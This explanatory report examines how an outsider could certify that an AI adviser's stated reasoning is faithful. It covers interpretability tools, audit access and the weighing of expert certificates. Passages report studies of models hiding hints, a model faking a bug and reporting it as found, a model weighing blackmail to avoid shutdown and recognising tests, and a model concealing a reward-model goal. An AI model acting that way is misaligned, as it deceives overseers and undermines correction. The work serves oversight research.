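If training teaches a model to hide what influences it, the certifier might look for what the training changed. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. It answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without. The hints therefore decided many of its answers, so the model is a good test case.

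They then applied transcoders trained on the original model. Where these fail to reproduce the retrained model's activations, the retraining has probably added new computation. Most of it was in layers 20 to 23. Two features were also active on every test prompt in the retrained model and on none in the original.

But the transcoders could not distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes in how the model formats its answers. The signal specific to the hint was about ten times smaller than the total change. The pattern of changes was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (a correlation of 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but if most of the change concerns formatting, we would expect a high correlation anyway.

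For the ships, this method would require a copy of the adviser from before the suspect training. Even then, a positive result would show that training had changed the model, not that the note had affected this recommendation.

### Descriptions of activations

A score or a list of layers gives a certifier little idea of what to test next, so researchers have also developed ways to describe a model's activations in words. A sentence such as "the adviser is weighing the minister's preference" is easy to understand but may itself be false. A language model that had seen the briefing file could have guessed that sentence without using the activations. To check a description, researchers can use it to predict something that its writer has not seen, or change the activations it describes and see whether the adviser behaves as expected.

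In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five passages in which it is active, then sorts the features into groups. Another language model receives a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. It succeeded about 81 to 83 percent of the time with automatic groups of roughly the size that people make, and 67 percent with human-made groups. On 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely.

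But everyone knew in advance to expect the step through Texas. In arithmetic, the same method almost never named the mechanism. A good score therefore shows that a label fits its group, but the label may still leave out how the model reached its answer.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels groups by which input words activate them and which next tokens they promote on the prompts in question. Another language model then tries to predict these effects from the label alone. On questions about state capitals, predictions from automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input effects, against 0.78 for human labels. For output effects, automatic labels did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. Some labels scored below these averages. For the group that makes the model say "Austin", the automatic input label scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67.

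Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a case in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives harmful medical advice. They found groups of features behind the advice and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. This case is closer to the minister's problem than the one about state capitals, but they were looking for the source of a fault they already knew about.

### Models trained to explain themselves

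Another approach is to train the describing model on many examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about a second copy, which stays unchanged. Some questions are about what a feature represents, and the researchers compare the answers with existing descriptions. A language model acting as judge gave the trained copy 76 points out of 100. A much larger Llama model trained for the same task scored 74 in its best version, and reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored 59.

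The comparison is only as good as the existing descriptions. When another model used them to predict how active the features would be, its predictions correlated with the real activity at only 0.43. A trained copy could therefore agree closely with a poor description.

Researchers can check the answers to other questions by experiment. They ask the trained copy whether the original's output would change if they removed a hint from the prompt or replaced some of the original's activations, then they make the change and compare the result with the prediction. In the example of the ships, the certifier could ask whether the adviser would still recommend withdrawal without the note. A certifier who can remove the note doesn't need the prediction, but a file may contain thousands of sentences, and a trained copy could suggest which ones to remove first.

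### Reading single words from activations

The largest models in this group of studies are Anthropic's. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key results on other Claude models. Their tool, the J-lens, translates a list of activations into the words that those activations make the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer k, they compute the average effect of a small change in the list x(k) on the lists in the final layer:

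J(k) = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(k, t).

Here t is the token where the change occurs and t′ is the same token or a later one. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts, to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from what it is about to say in one particular text. Apart from some rescaling, the score for every word or piece of a word is then

scores = W J(k) x(k),

where W is the table of weights that the model itself uses to turn its final list into scores for the next token. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

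In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to find a bug in software and failed. It then decided to insert a bug and report it as one it had found. The readout contained "panic" at the point where the model changed its plan and "fake" on the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the readouts by changing them. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the readout showed "Soccer". They replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. Across many similar trials with different categories, the replacement put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

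They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the J-lens can express and the rest. That part typically accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation, but exchanging it alone put the new word in the top five in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent for exchanging the rest. The readouts are therefore closely connected to what the model can report, but they may not include everything that influences it.

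In another test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant that learns it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent this. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readout suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 normal runs, but in 13 with the patterns for such words removed. Recognising the test had thus helped to prevent blackmail in some runs, although the model still did not attempt it in most of the altered runs.

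The J-lens also worked on a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to hide its goal of pleasing reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing in its readouts, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in those of a comparison model without the goal. Someone who didn't know which words to look for would have seen them in a list of 25, alongside "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

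In the ship case, the word "minister" in a readout could mean that the note was influencing the recommendation or only that the adviser had understood it, because a list of words does not show how they relate. The tool that Karvonen and colleagues tested produces whole sentences, but it did not solve this problem either. The certifier would still have to remove the pattern for "minister" and compare the effect with that of removing the pattern for a control word.

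If "minister" did not appear in the readout, that would be weak evidence that the adviser had not used the note. The J-lens covers only single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to express, such as "what the minister wants to hear". Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the representations the J-lens reads. A learned habit of agreeing with ministers might be one such behaviour.

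### What a test on advice would need

The error rates above all come from questions with known answers, many of them multiple-choice, rather than from open-ended advice. Researchers tested the detectors for wrong or unfaithful reasoning on models with at most 12 billion parameters. The J-lens audits come closest to the minister's situation because they involve long tasks and models that people use for real work. But they are selected cases without a detection rate, and Anthropic has since replaced the newest model in the study, Opus 4.6.

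A proper test on advice would need cases in which researchers know the cause of a recommendation without relying on the rationale, the detector or a reader's impression. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which concludes that metric-based detectors fail where models are wrong, describes a way to build such cases with a hint. The researchers tell the model "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure", where X is the correct answer. They keep only the cases in which the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and the chain of thought never mentions it. They then hide the hint from the probe, so the probe can't succeed just by spotting it.

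The same paper also creates unfaithful reasoning by telling a model the correct answer and asking for a convincing derivation. This is easier, but a test for the minister should not depend on it, because an adviser that followed the note without being told to may write differently from one told to justify withdrawal.

For the ships, researchers could write several hundred briefing files and run the adviser repeatedly on each, with and without a note on the minister's wishes. A case would count as unfaithful if the note changes the most likely recommendation and the rationale doesn't mention the note. The test must also include files in which the same note makes no difference. Otherwise, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every file that contains a note.

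Labels are harder to assign because advice varies from run to run. Suppose the adviser recommends withdrawal in 80 of 100 runs with the note and in 30 of 100 without it. The note was decisive for this file because it changed the usual advice from "keep" to "withdraw". But about 30 of the 80 withdrawals might have happened anyway, and no one can tell which ones. Researchers can therefore confidently label the note decisive for the file, but not for every rationale written about it.

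The number of test cases matters too. If a detector catches all of 59 independent unfaithful cases, its designers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than about one in twenty of that kind, because a detector that missed one in twenty would have only a 5 percent chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹). Other kinds of undisclosed factor need their own cases. CRV transferred poorly between tasks, so a detector trained on notes from private secretaries should also be tested on factors absent from its training data, such as the order of the pages or a habit the adviser acquired in training.

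The test files would have to be as long and untidy as real ones, and the adviser would need its usual tools. Since real briefing files are secret, outside researchers can't judge how closely their invented files resemble real ones. The ministry would have to help write the test, or run it itself on files it never releases.

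## How an outsider can know that the right model was inspected and honestly reported

Even a detector that passes such a test doesn't help the minister if the certifier runs it on the wrong model, or runs it ten times and reports only the clean result. The minister sees a signed statement about fuel, a submarine and a storm. Getting from the adviser to that statement takes several steps, and someone could do any of them wrong, by accident or on purpose.

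### From the adviser to the signature

The certifier first needs the model that gave the advice. Developers update their models often, and the ministry may have its own version, so the certifier could easily get the wrong one by mistake. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) also describes deliberate substitution, in which the owner of a confidential model uses one model to make decisions and another to explain them, switches models for particular inputs, or changes the model after an audit.

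If the ministry holds its own copy of the weights, it can detect a substitution by comparing its copy's hash with the certifier's. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The ministry can't make this check if the adviser runs on the developer's servers, because it has no file to hash.

The certifier also needs the text that the adviser processed. Apart from small rounding differences, a model's activations depend only on its weights and that text, so the certifier can recompute them weeks later from a complete record. The record has to include the adviser's standing instructions, the results from its tools and its whole chain of thought. The ministry itself may supply an incomplete record. For example, a private secretary who did not want to discuss the note could leave it out of the certifier's copy of the file.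 The inspection would then find that no note had influenced the model, which would be correct only for the incomplete file.

A broader certificate, such as "this adviser discloses the minister's preferences when they matter", would require many test files, and whoever picks the files can pick easy ones. For example, if a file says that the tanks are empty and a hurricane is coming, no note about the minister's preferences will change the recommendation, so the file can't test whether the adviser discloses preferences that matter. The certifier should therefore write the files or draw them at random from real ones.

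The tools also let a developer choose among many possible results. Someone drawing an attribution graph decides which token to trace, how much to prune and how to group the features. Suppose an adviser's answer depends on a decisive undisclosed factor, each analysis has a 90 percent chance of detecting it, and the developer runs ten analyses whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one analysis misses the factor is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and the developer can publish only that one. Eftekharizadeh's rule is that researchers should fix the analysis before looking at the data that will decide the question. This would prevent such selection if the certifier also published every result.

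Developers have a reason to report selectively. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, litigants and competitors a guide to them, which it could avoid by keeping quiet. Buyers who can't tell good systems from bad ones then discount everyone's claims equally. If developers certified themselves, an honest developer's certificate would therefore be worth little more than a dishonest developer's.

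An outside certifier could inspect the model, but only with the developer's cooperation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that outside auditors may lack access to critical data, while internal ones may have conflicts of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors' pay not to depend on their findings, but admit that this is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. In other fields, a common rule treats a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors would struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

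Training can also make an inspection tool show harmless reasons for a decision the model made on other grounds. Even an independent certifier with the right model and the right file could then sign a false certificate in good faith.

### Why an inspector needs more than the answers

Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access to models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and alter the model's weights and activations. They use "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, training data and other information about how the developer built the model.

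In the case of the ships, a certifier with black-box access can delete the note and ask again, but has little help in deciding what else to test. Marks and colleagues trained a model to hide its goal. White-box access let researchers find a feature for that goal, and an auditor with the training records could have known to look for it.

A model's outputs are also misleading when it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. An inspector who saw only its normal runs would have been too optimistic about its behaviour.

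The organisation that runs the model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists risks that depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. A test of the finished model shortly before release can't reveal these risks. For the minister, the most important procedure is record-keeping, meaning who stores the adviser's logs and who can edit them.

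### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort inspections into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor sees and has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says is true |
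| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews with staff | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 | Years | All weights and activations, training data, any relevant employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The above, plus hardware checks, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

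They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, but AAL-4 appeared infeasible.

A certificate based on the model's internals would need AAL-3, the first level with complete white-box access and comprehensive interpretability research. AAL-2 auditors get some access to internals, for instance to investigate whether a model underperforms on purpose. They also use statistical signatures to check that the model they examine is the one in use.

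The bounded certificate, which covers only a named list of factors, needs less access. To find out whether the note was decisive, the certifier has to run the right adviser on edited files. AAL-2 access should be enough for that if the ministry supplies the real file and the developer isn't cheating.

Greater access would not fix the tools' flaws. If an attribution graph misses the note, an AAL-3 auditor will truthfully report a graph without it. Brundage and colleagues also accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high, as they probably are in a naval standoff.

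The levels are for audits of a company's safety and security over months or years, but the minister needs an answer about one recommendation before the storm arrives. A certifier would therefore have to inspect the adviser and agree on the tests beforehand, then run only those tests on the day. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those change. If the developer had updated the adviser since the inspection, the results might not apply to its recommendation.

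### Proving that the developer followed the procedure

Cryptography offers a way to check some of this without giving the inspector the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information it depends on. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit applicant who proves that they earn less than the $30,000 limit without disclosing their exact income.

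Software first rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, C. The prover then shows that they know a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y.

In the example, x is the $30,000 limit, w is the applicant's income and y is the answer "eligible". For a confidential AI model, x would be the input, w the model's weights and y the output. A cheating prover has a negligible chance of passing the check.

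ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues, applies this to explanations. In its example, a bank uses a confidential model to refuse a loan. The bank may prefer to give a harmless explanation, because the applicant could use the real one to prove discrimination in court.

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights. The commitment reveals nothing about them, but the bank can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones.
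2. A customer applies, and the model decides.
3. The bank computes an explanation of the decision using an agreed method.
4. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights. The customer's computer checks the proof.

The agreed method is LIME, a common way to explain a model from its behaviour. It creates several hundred slightly altered copies of the application, z(1), z(2) and so on, and runs the model f on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of the application's details that gives nearly the same answers, by choosing the weights v that minimise

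Σ π(i) × (f(z(i)) − v · z(i))² + ‖v‖₁.

The factor π(i) can give more importance to copies close to the original, and the last term pushes unimportant weights to zero. The details with the largest weights, perhaps income and existing debts, become the explanation. LIME is similar to a certifier editing the briefing file and watching the recommendation, except that LIME makes many small changes at once.

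The bank could cheat by choosing altered copies that make its decision look fair. In ExpProof, the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the copies, so neither side can choose them alone. A certifier could use the same method to draw test files for the naval adviser.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on very small models. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and their random forests had five or six decision trees each. Each application had 14 to 23 details. For the neural networks, with 300 altered copies, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds. A version that first looks for a similar application that would get the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check.

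The proof establishes that the bank used the committed weights and followed the agreed procedure, but not that the explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a fully trustworthy explanation would also have to be faithful, stable and able to withstand realistic attacks, and that their method deals only with checking an explanation while the model stays secret. The method also can't reveal that the committed model was corrupt from the start. For that, they point to proofs of training, which show how a developer produced the weights. They call these proofs well studied, but Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research concerns proofs about running a model and that training remains underexplored.

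### What it would take for an attribution graph

A network with two layers of 16 units and 23 inputs has fewer than a thousand weights. Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model in several of the detection studies, has roughly ten million times as many. Specialised systems can handle much larger networks. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

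A proof for an attribution graph would have to cover much more than one run of the model. The developer would commit to the weights, the transcoder that supplies the readable features, and the rules for pruning. It would then have to prove that the model ran on the right file, that the transcoder produced these features and corrections, and that every edge has the correct strength. Each intervention used to confirm a path would add at least one more run and one more proof.

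Checking a result can take less work than finding it, which makes some steps easier to prove. The pruning step needs the matrix B = (I − M)⁻¹ − I, and inverting a matrix takes a lot of computation. But the developer could compute B in the ordinary way and prove only that (I − M)(I + B) = I, which takes one matrix multiplication. Yadav and colleagues use the same idea for LIME, proving that the weights are close to the best possible instead of repeating the search for them.

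Rounding would cause more trouble. The proof software works with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded their networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. A transcoder feature is active only above a threshold, and rounding could switch it on or off, so the graph in the proof might differ slightly from the real adviser's. And no proof can cover a person's judgement in labelling a feature "storm". If another language model writes the labels, the developer could prove that this model wrote them, but not that they are right.

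The ship case is more complicated because the prover has to know all the secrets, but the developer has the weights and the ministry has the file. Either the developer's staff read the file, or the weights go onto the ministry's machines, or the two sides need more complicated cryptography that lets them compute together without sharing the weights or the file.

Even if the engineers solved all this, the developer could still send the minister a valid proof of a graph that misses the note. The proof would make the minister nearly certain that the developer had computed the graph correctly, without a swapped model or altered results, but not that the graph was complete. The developer could also compute twenty graphs and publish the proof for the one that looked best, unless both sides had agreed beforehand which graph to compute.

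Proving what the adviser recommends with and without the note would probably be more useful, and it would be easier because it requires proofs only of ordinary runs.

### Who inspects the models in 2026

Developers already examine their models' internal states before release. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, have included such analyses since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its own researchers did this work, including the J-lens audit of Opus 4.6.

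Outside reviewers have mostly had to work from what the company told them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025 and lists three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages omitted from the public version of the report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence lets an outsider judge whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but not repeat an experiment on the model's activations.

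In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

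This is a big improvement on documents and interviews, but it doesn't cover the minister's case. METR assesses risks from Anthropic's models, not the reasons behind the advice a customer receives. It has no access to customer data, which would include a ministry's briefing file. It also has no access to the model's architecture, and it is hard to see how METR could build its own attribution graph without knowing how the model's layers connect. It would probably have to use Anthropic's tools.

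OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of their projects come close to claims about a model's reasoning.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether reasoning relevant to subversion (a model working against its own controls or those of its successors) would be detectable. A good answer would help a certifier decide how far to trust the chain of thought of OpenAI's models. But an adviser that leans towards what the minister wants isn't subverting anything, so it might pass.

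Goodfire will analyse model internals, which makes its work the closest to what a certifier would do. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the primary audience for this work, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If true, this suggests some independence, but also shows how easily a certifier could become part of the company it certifies.

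The terms allow for several of the failures in the chain from model to certificate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about them. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

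Critics, including Mowshowitz, say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The critics' case is stronger, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, an assessor who can publish a list of refusals gives outsiders information that a developer's own report doesn't.

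The law adds little so far. OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under that accord, it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, and safety controls are things like monitors and filters, not the rationale for a recommendation. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help a ministry find an independent certifier, but it would not require anyone to examine a model's reasoning.

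### When the adviser is classified

A defence ministry's adviser would probably run on a closed network, perhaps as a version that nobody else uses. Outsiders might then learn little about it from inspections of the public model. But if the weights are stored on the ministry's own machines, the ministry can fingerprint them, keep its own logs and stop the developer from changing the model unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for defence. A contract is the natural place to demand a copy of the weights, a right to inspect them and notice of every update.

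The certifier would need a security clearance to read the file and the developer's permission to examine the weights. Export controls may rule out foreign experts. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, can help by running a test while keeping each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems not in production.

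Secrecy also removes inspectors' right to tell the public what they were not allowed to see, a protection that METR and Transluce rely on. If the ministry strikes a paragraph from a secret report, nobody outside can object. A second team with security clearance, ideally chosen by neither the ministry nor the developer, could repeat the inspection. Few people have the skills for this, and many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would inspect.

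## What a leader who cannot read the evidence may conclude from it

Suppose an independent team has inspected the right copy of the naval adviser, used the complete briefing file and reported honestly. The minister receives a signed page stating that the inspection found no undisclosed factor behind the advice to withdraw the ships. The team attaches an attribution graph and forty pages about features and interventions. The minister can't judge either and has to decide before the storm arrives.

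In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such trust blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a layperson can still have reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. A minister who knows nothing about transcoders can find out how often a certifier has been right before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's approach, but accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling the experts' question themselves.

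### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. The two experts could be a developer who calls the adviser's rationale faithful and an outside evaluator who calls it unfaithful. A minister with a single certificate has to decide whether to believe it, but the same kinds of evidence apply.

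Most statements in a certifier's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can check them. An example is "The feature for the minister's preference had little influence on 'withdraw'." "We deleted the note, and the adviser still recommended withdrawal five times out of five" is closer to an exoteric statement, which a layperson can check, because an official could watch the test. Goldman thinks laypeople can also learn something from a debate they don't fully understand. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. The ministry could arrange such a debate by paying a second team to attack the certificate. But Goldman warns that an expert's quick, smooth answers may show only that the expert has practised.

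Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they all depend on the same source. Let H be the claim that no undisclosed factor was decisive, and let X and Y stand for two certifiers' endorsements of H. Hearing both endorsements multiplies the odds of H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction is what the first certifier contributes, and the second is what the other certifier adds. Goldman's extreme case is a guru's disciple, who repeats whatever the guru believes, true or false. The second fraction is then 1, so the disciple's agreement adds nothing. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, two teams that read graphs made with the same transcoder will tend to miss the same things. The minister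 should therefore ask whether the second team used different tools.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since they show that established experts consider someone competent in the field's methods. The minister needs to know whether attribution graphs are reliable on naval advice, but a certifier's doctorate in interpretability shows only that the certifier can make one properly. Goldman mentions that Robyn Dawes, in a critique of the mental health professions, found their expertise very doubtful despite their many credentials.

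A certifier's interests are easier for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to prefer a certifier that the developer doesn't pay, but choosing one doesn't protect the minister against a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money and recognition may habitually exaggerate their evidence, especially to outsiders. Independent interpretability researchers would also benefit if governments came to trust certificates.

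Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. Laypeople can use it because some answers that only experts can judge at first become easy to check later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Goldman adds that experts with proven records can train others and vouch for them, which gives laypeople a reason to trust those others too.

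Leaders can't check certificates against events in this way. The ships will return to port and the storm will hit or miss the strait, but none of this will show whether the note produced the advice. A certifier could issue false certificates for years without anyone noticing.

The ministry can create a track record instead. Its officials could prepare 100 briefing files, use repeated runs to establish which have a decisive undisclosed factor, and seal the answers. The certifier would then inspect the model on each file without editing the text, and the officials would check its findings against the sealed answers and count the mistakes. The minister could understand that count without understanding the method. So far, detectors' published error rates come from tests on quizzes and puzzles rather than advice, so no certifier can apply those rates to the ship case.

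### What a pass and a flag are worth

An example with invented rates shows how the minister could use such a count. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations have a decisive undisclosed factor. The certifier's tool flags 80 percent of these and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the other 900.

| Result | Decisive undisclosed factor | No such factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 90 | 170 |
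| Pass | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Before the inspection, the chance that the ship recommendation had a decisive undisclosed factor was 10 percent. A pass lowers that chance to 20 in 830, or about 2.4 percent, and a flag raises it to 80 in 170, or about 47 percent.

A flag in this example is therefore wrong slightly more often than it is right, even though the tool catches most of the bad cases. The flag is only a statistical warning, unlike a path that the certifier has confirmed by experiment. The right response is to look for the cause and test it rather than discard the advice.

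Now suppose that the tool detects 80 percent of undisclosed factors in multiple-choice questions but only 20 percent in long advice, with the same 10 percent rate of false alarms. On long advice, it will pass 80 of the 100 bad recommendations along with 810 good ones. The chance that a passed recommendation is bad is therefore 80 in 890, or about 9 percent, barely below the original 10 percent. A flag raises the chance only to 18 percent. If detection fell to 10 percent, the tool would flag good and bad recommendations equally often, and its results would carry no information.

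The certificate could have the same wording in all these cases. Its value to the minister depends on what is known about the tool's error rates on this kind of advice. If the minister thinks detection rates of 80 and 20 percent are equally likely, the average is 50 percent, and after a pass there is still about a 6 percent chance that the stated reasoning is false. A certificate from a tool that nobody has tested on advice deserves less weight than its result suggests, but it may still deserve some.

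A second inspection helps if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. With the original rates, a second pass would reduce the chance from 2.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the second team used the same tool and made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 2.4 percent, for the reason Goldman gives.

The figure of 100 bad recommendations in 1,000 is also a guess. If the true number were 300, a recommendation that passed would still have an almost 9 percent chance of being bad, even with the better tool. Hint experiments show that models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer, but they don't measure how often something in a real briefing file changes a recommendation. The ministry could estimate this for its own adviser by running old files with and without notes like the private secretary's.

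### The polygraph

Governments have used the polygraph, another instrument that is supposed to reveal internal states to people who can't judge the readings themselves. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the record whether that person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed its use for screening staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories.

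The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. It then calculated the results for a sensitive setting, which catches most spies, and a strict one, which limits false alarms.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

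Only about one in 200 employees who fail on the sensitive setting is a spy. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, yet it clears eight of the ten spies. Declaring every employee loyal would be correct for 99.9 percent of them. A single accuracy figure could mislead the minister in the same way, so the certificate needs separate rates for missed factors and false alarms.

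The council also doubted that research results would hold up in practice. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes with little at stake. A question about a specific incident, such as "Did you see the victim on Monday?", has a clear answer. Screening relies on vague questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not know what counts. The council concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower. A bounded certificate resembles the question about Monday, because it concerns a named list that includes the private secretary's note. The strong certificate is closer to screening, because it covers every possible undisclosed factor.

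The council was also concerned about countermeasures, since a trained spy may be able to control the responses that the machine records. It still thought polygraph screening could deter spies and prompt confessions, because these effects depend on people's belief in the test. Certificates might similarly encourage developers to train their advisers more carefully. But the council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme and take the council's findings into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

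Checking an AI adviser differs from screening for spies with a polygraph in two ways that favour interpretability. First, spies are very rare, whereas decisive undisclosed factors may be fairly common. This matters because if only one recommendation in 1,000 had such a factor, a flag from the tool in the earlier example would be right less than 1 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. Second, the council recommended using a failed polygraph test only as a trigger for further investigation, and noted that no more accurate follow-up test exists. The certifier of an AI adviser does have a more accurate test, at least when the suspected factor is in the file, because the certifier can delete it and run the model again.

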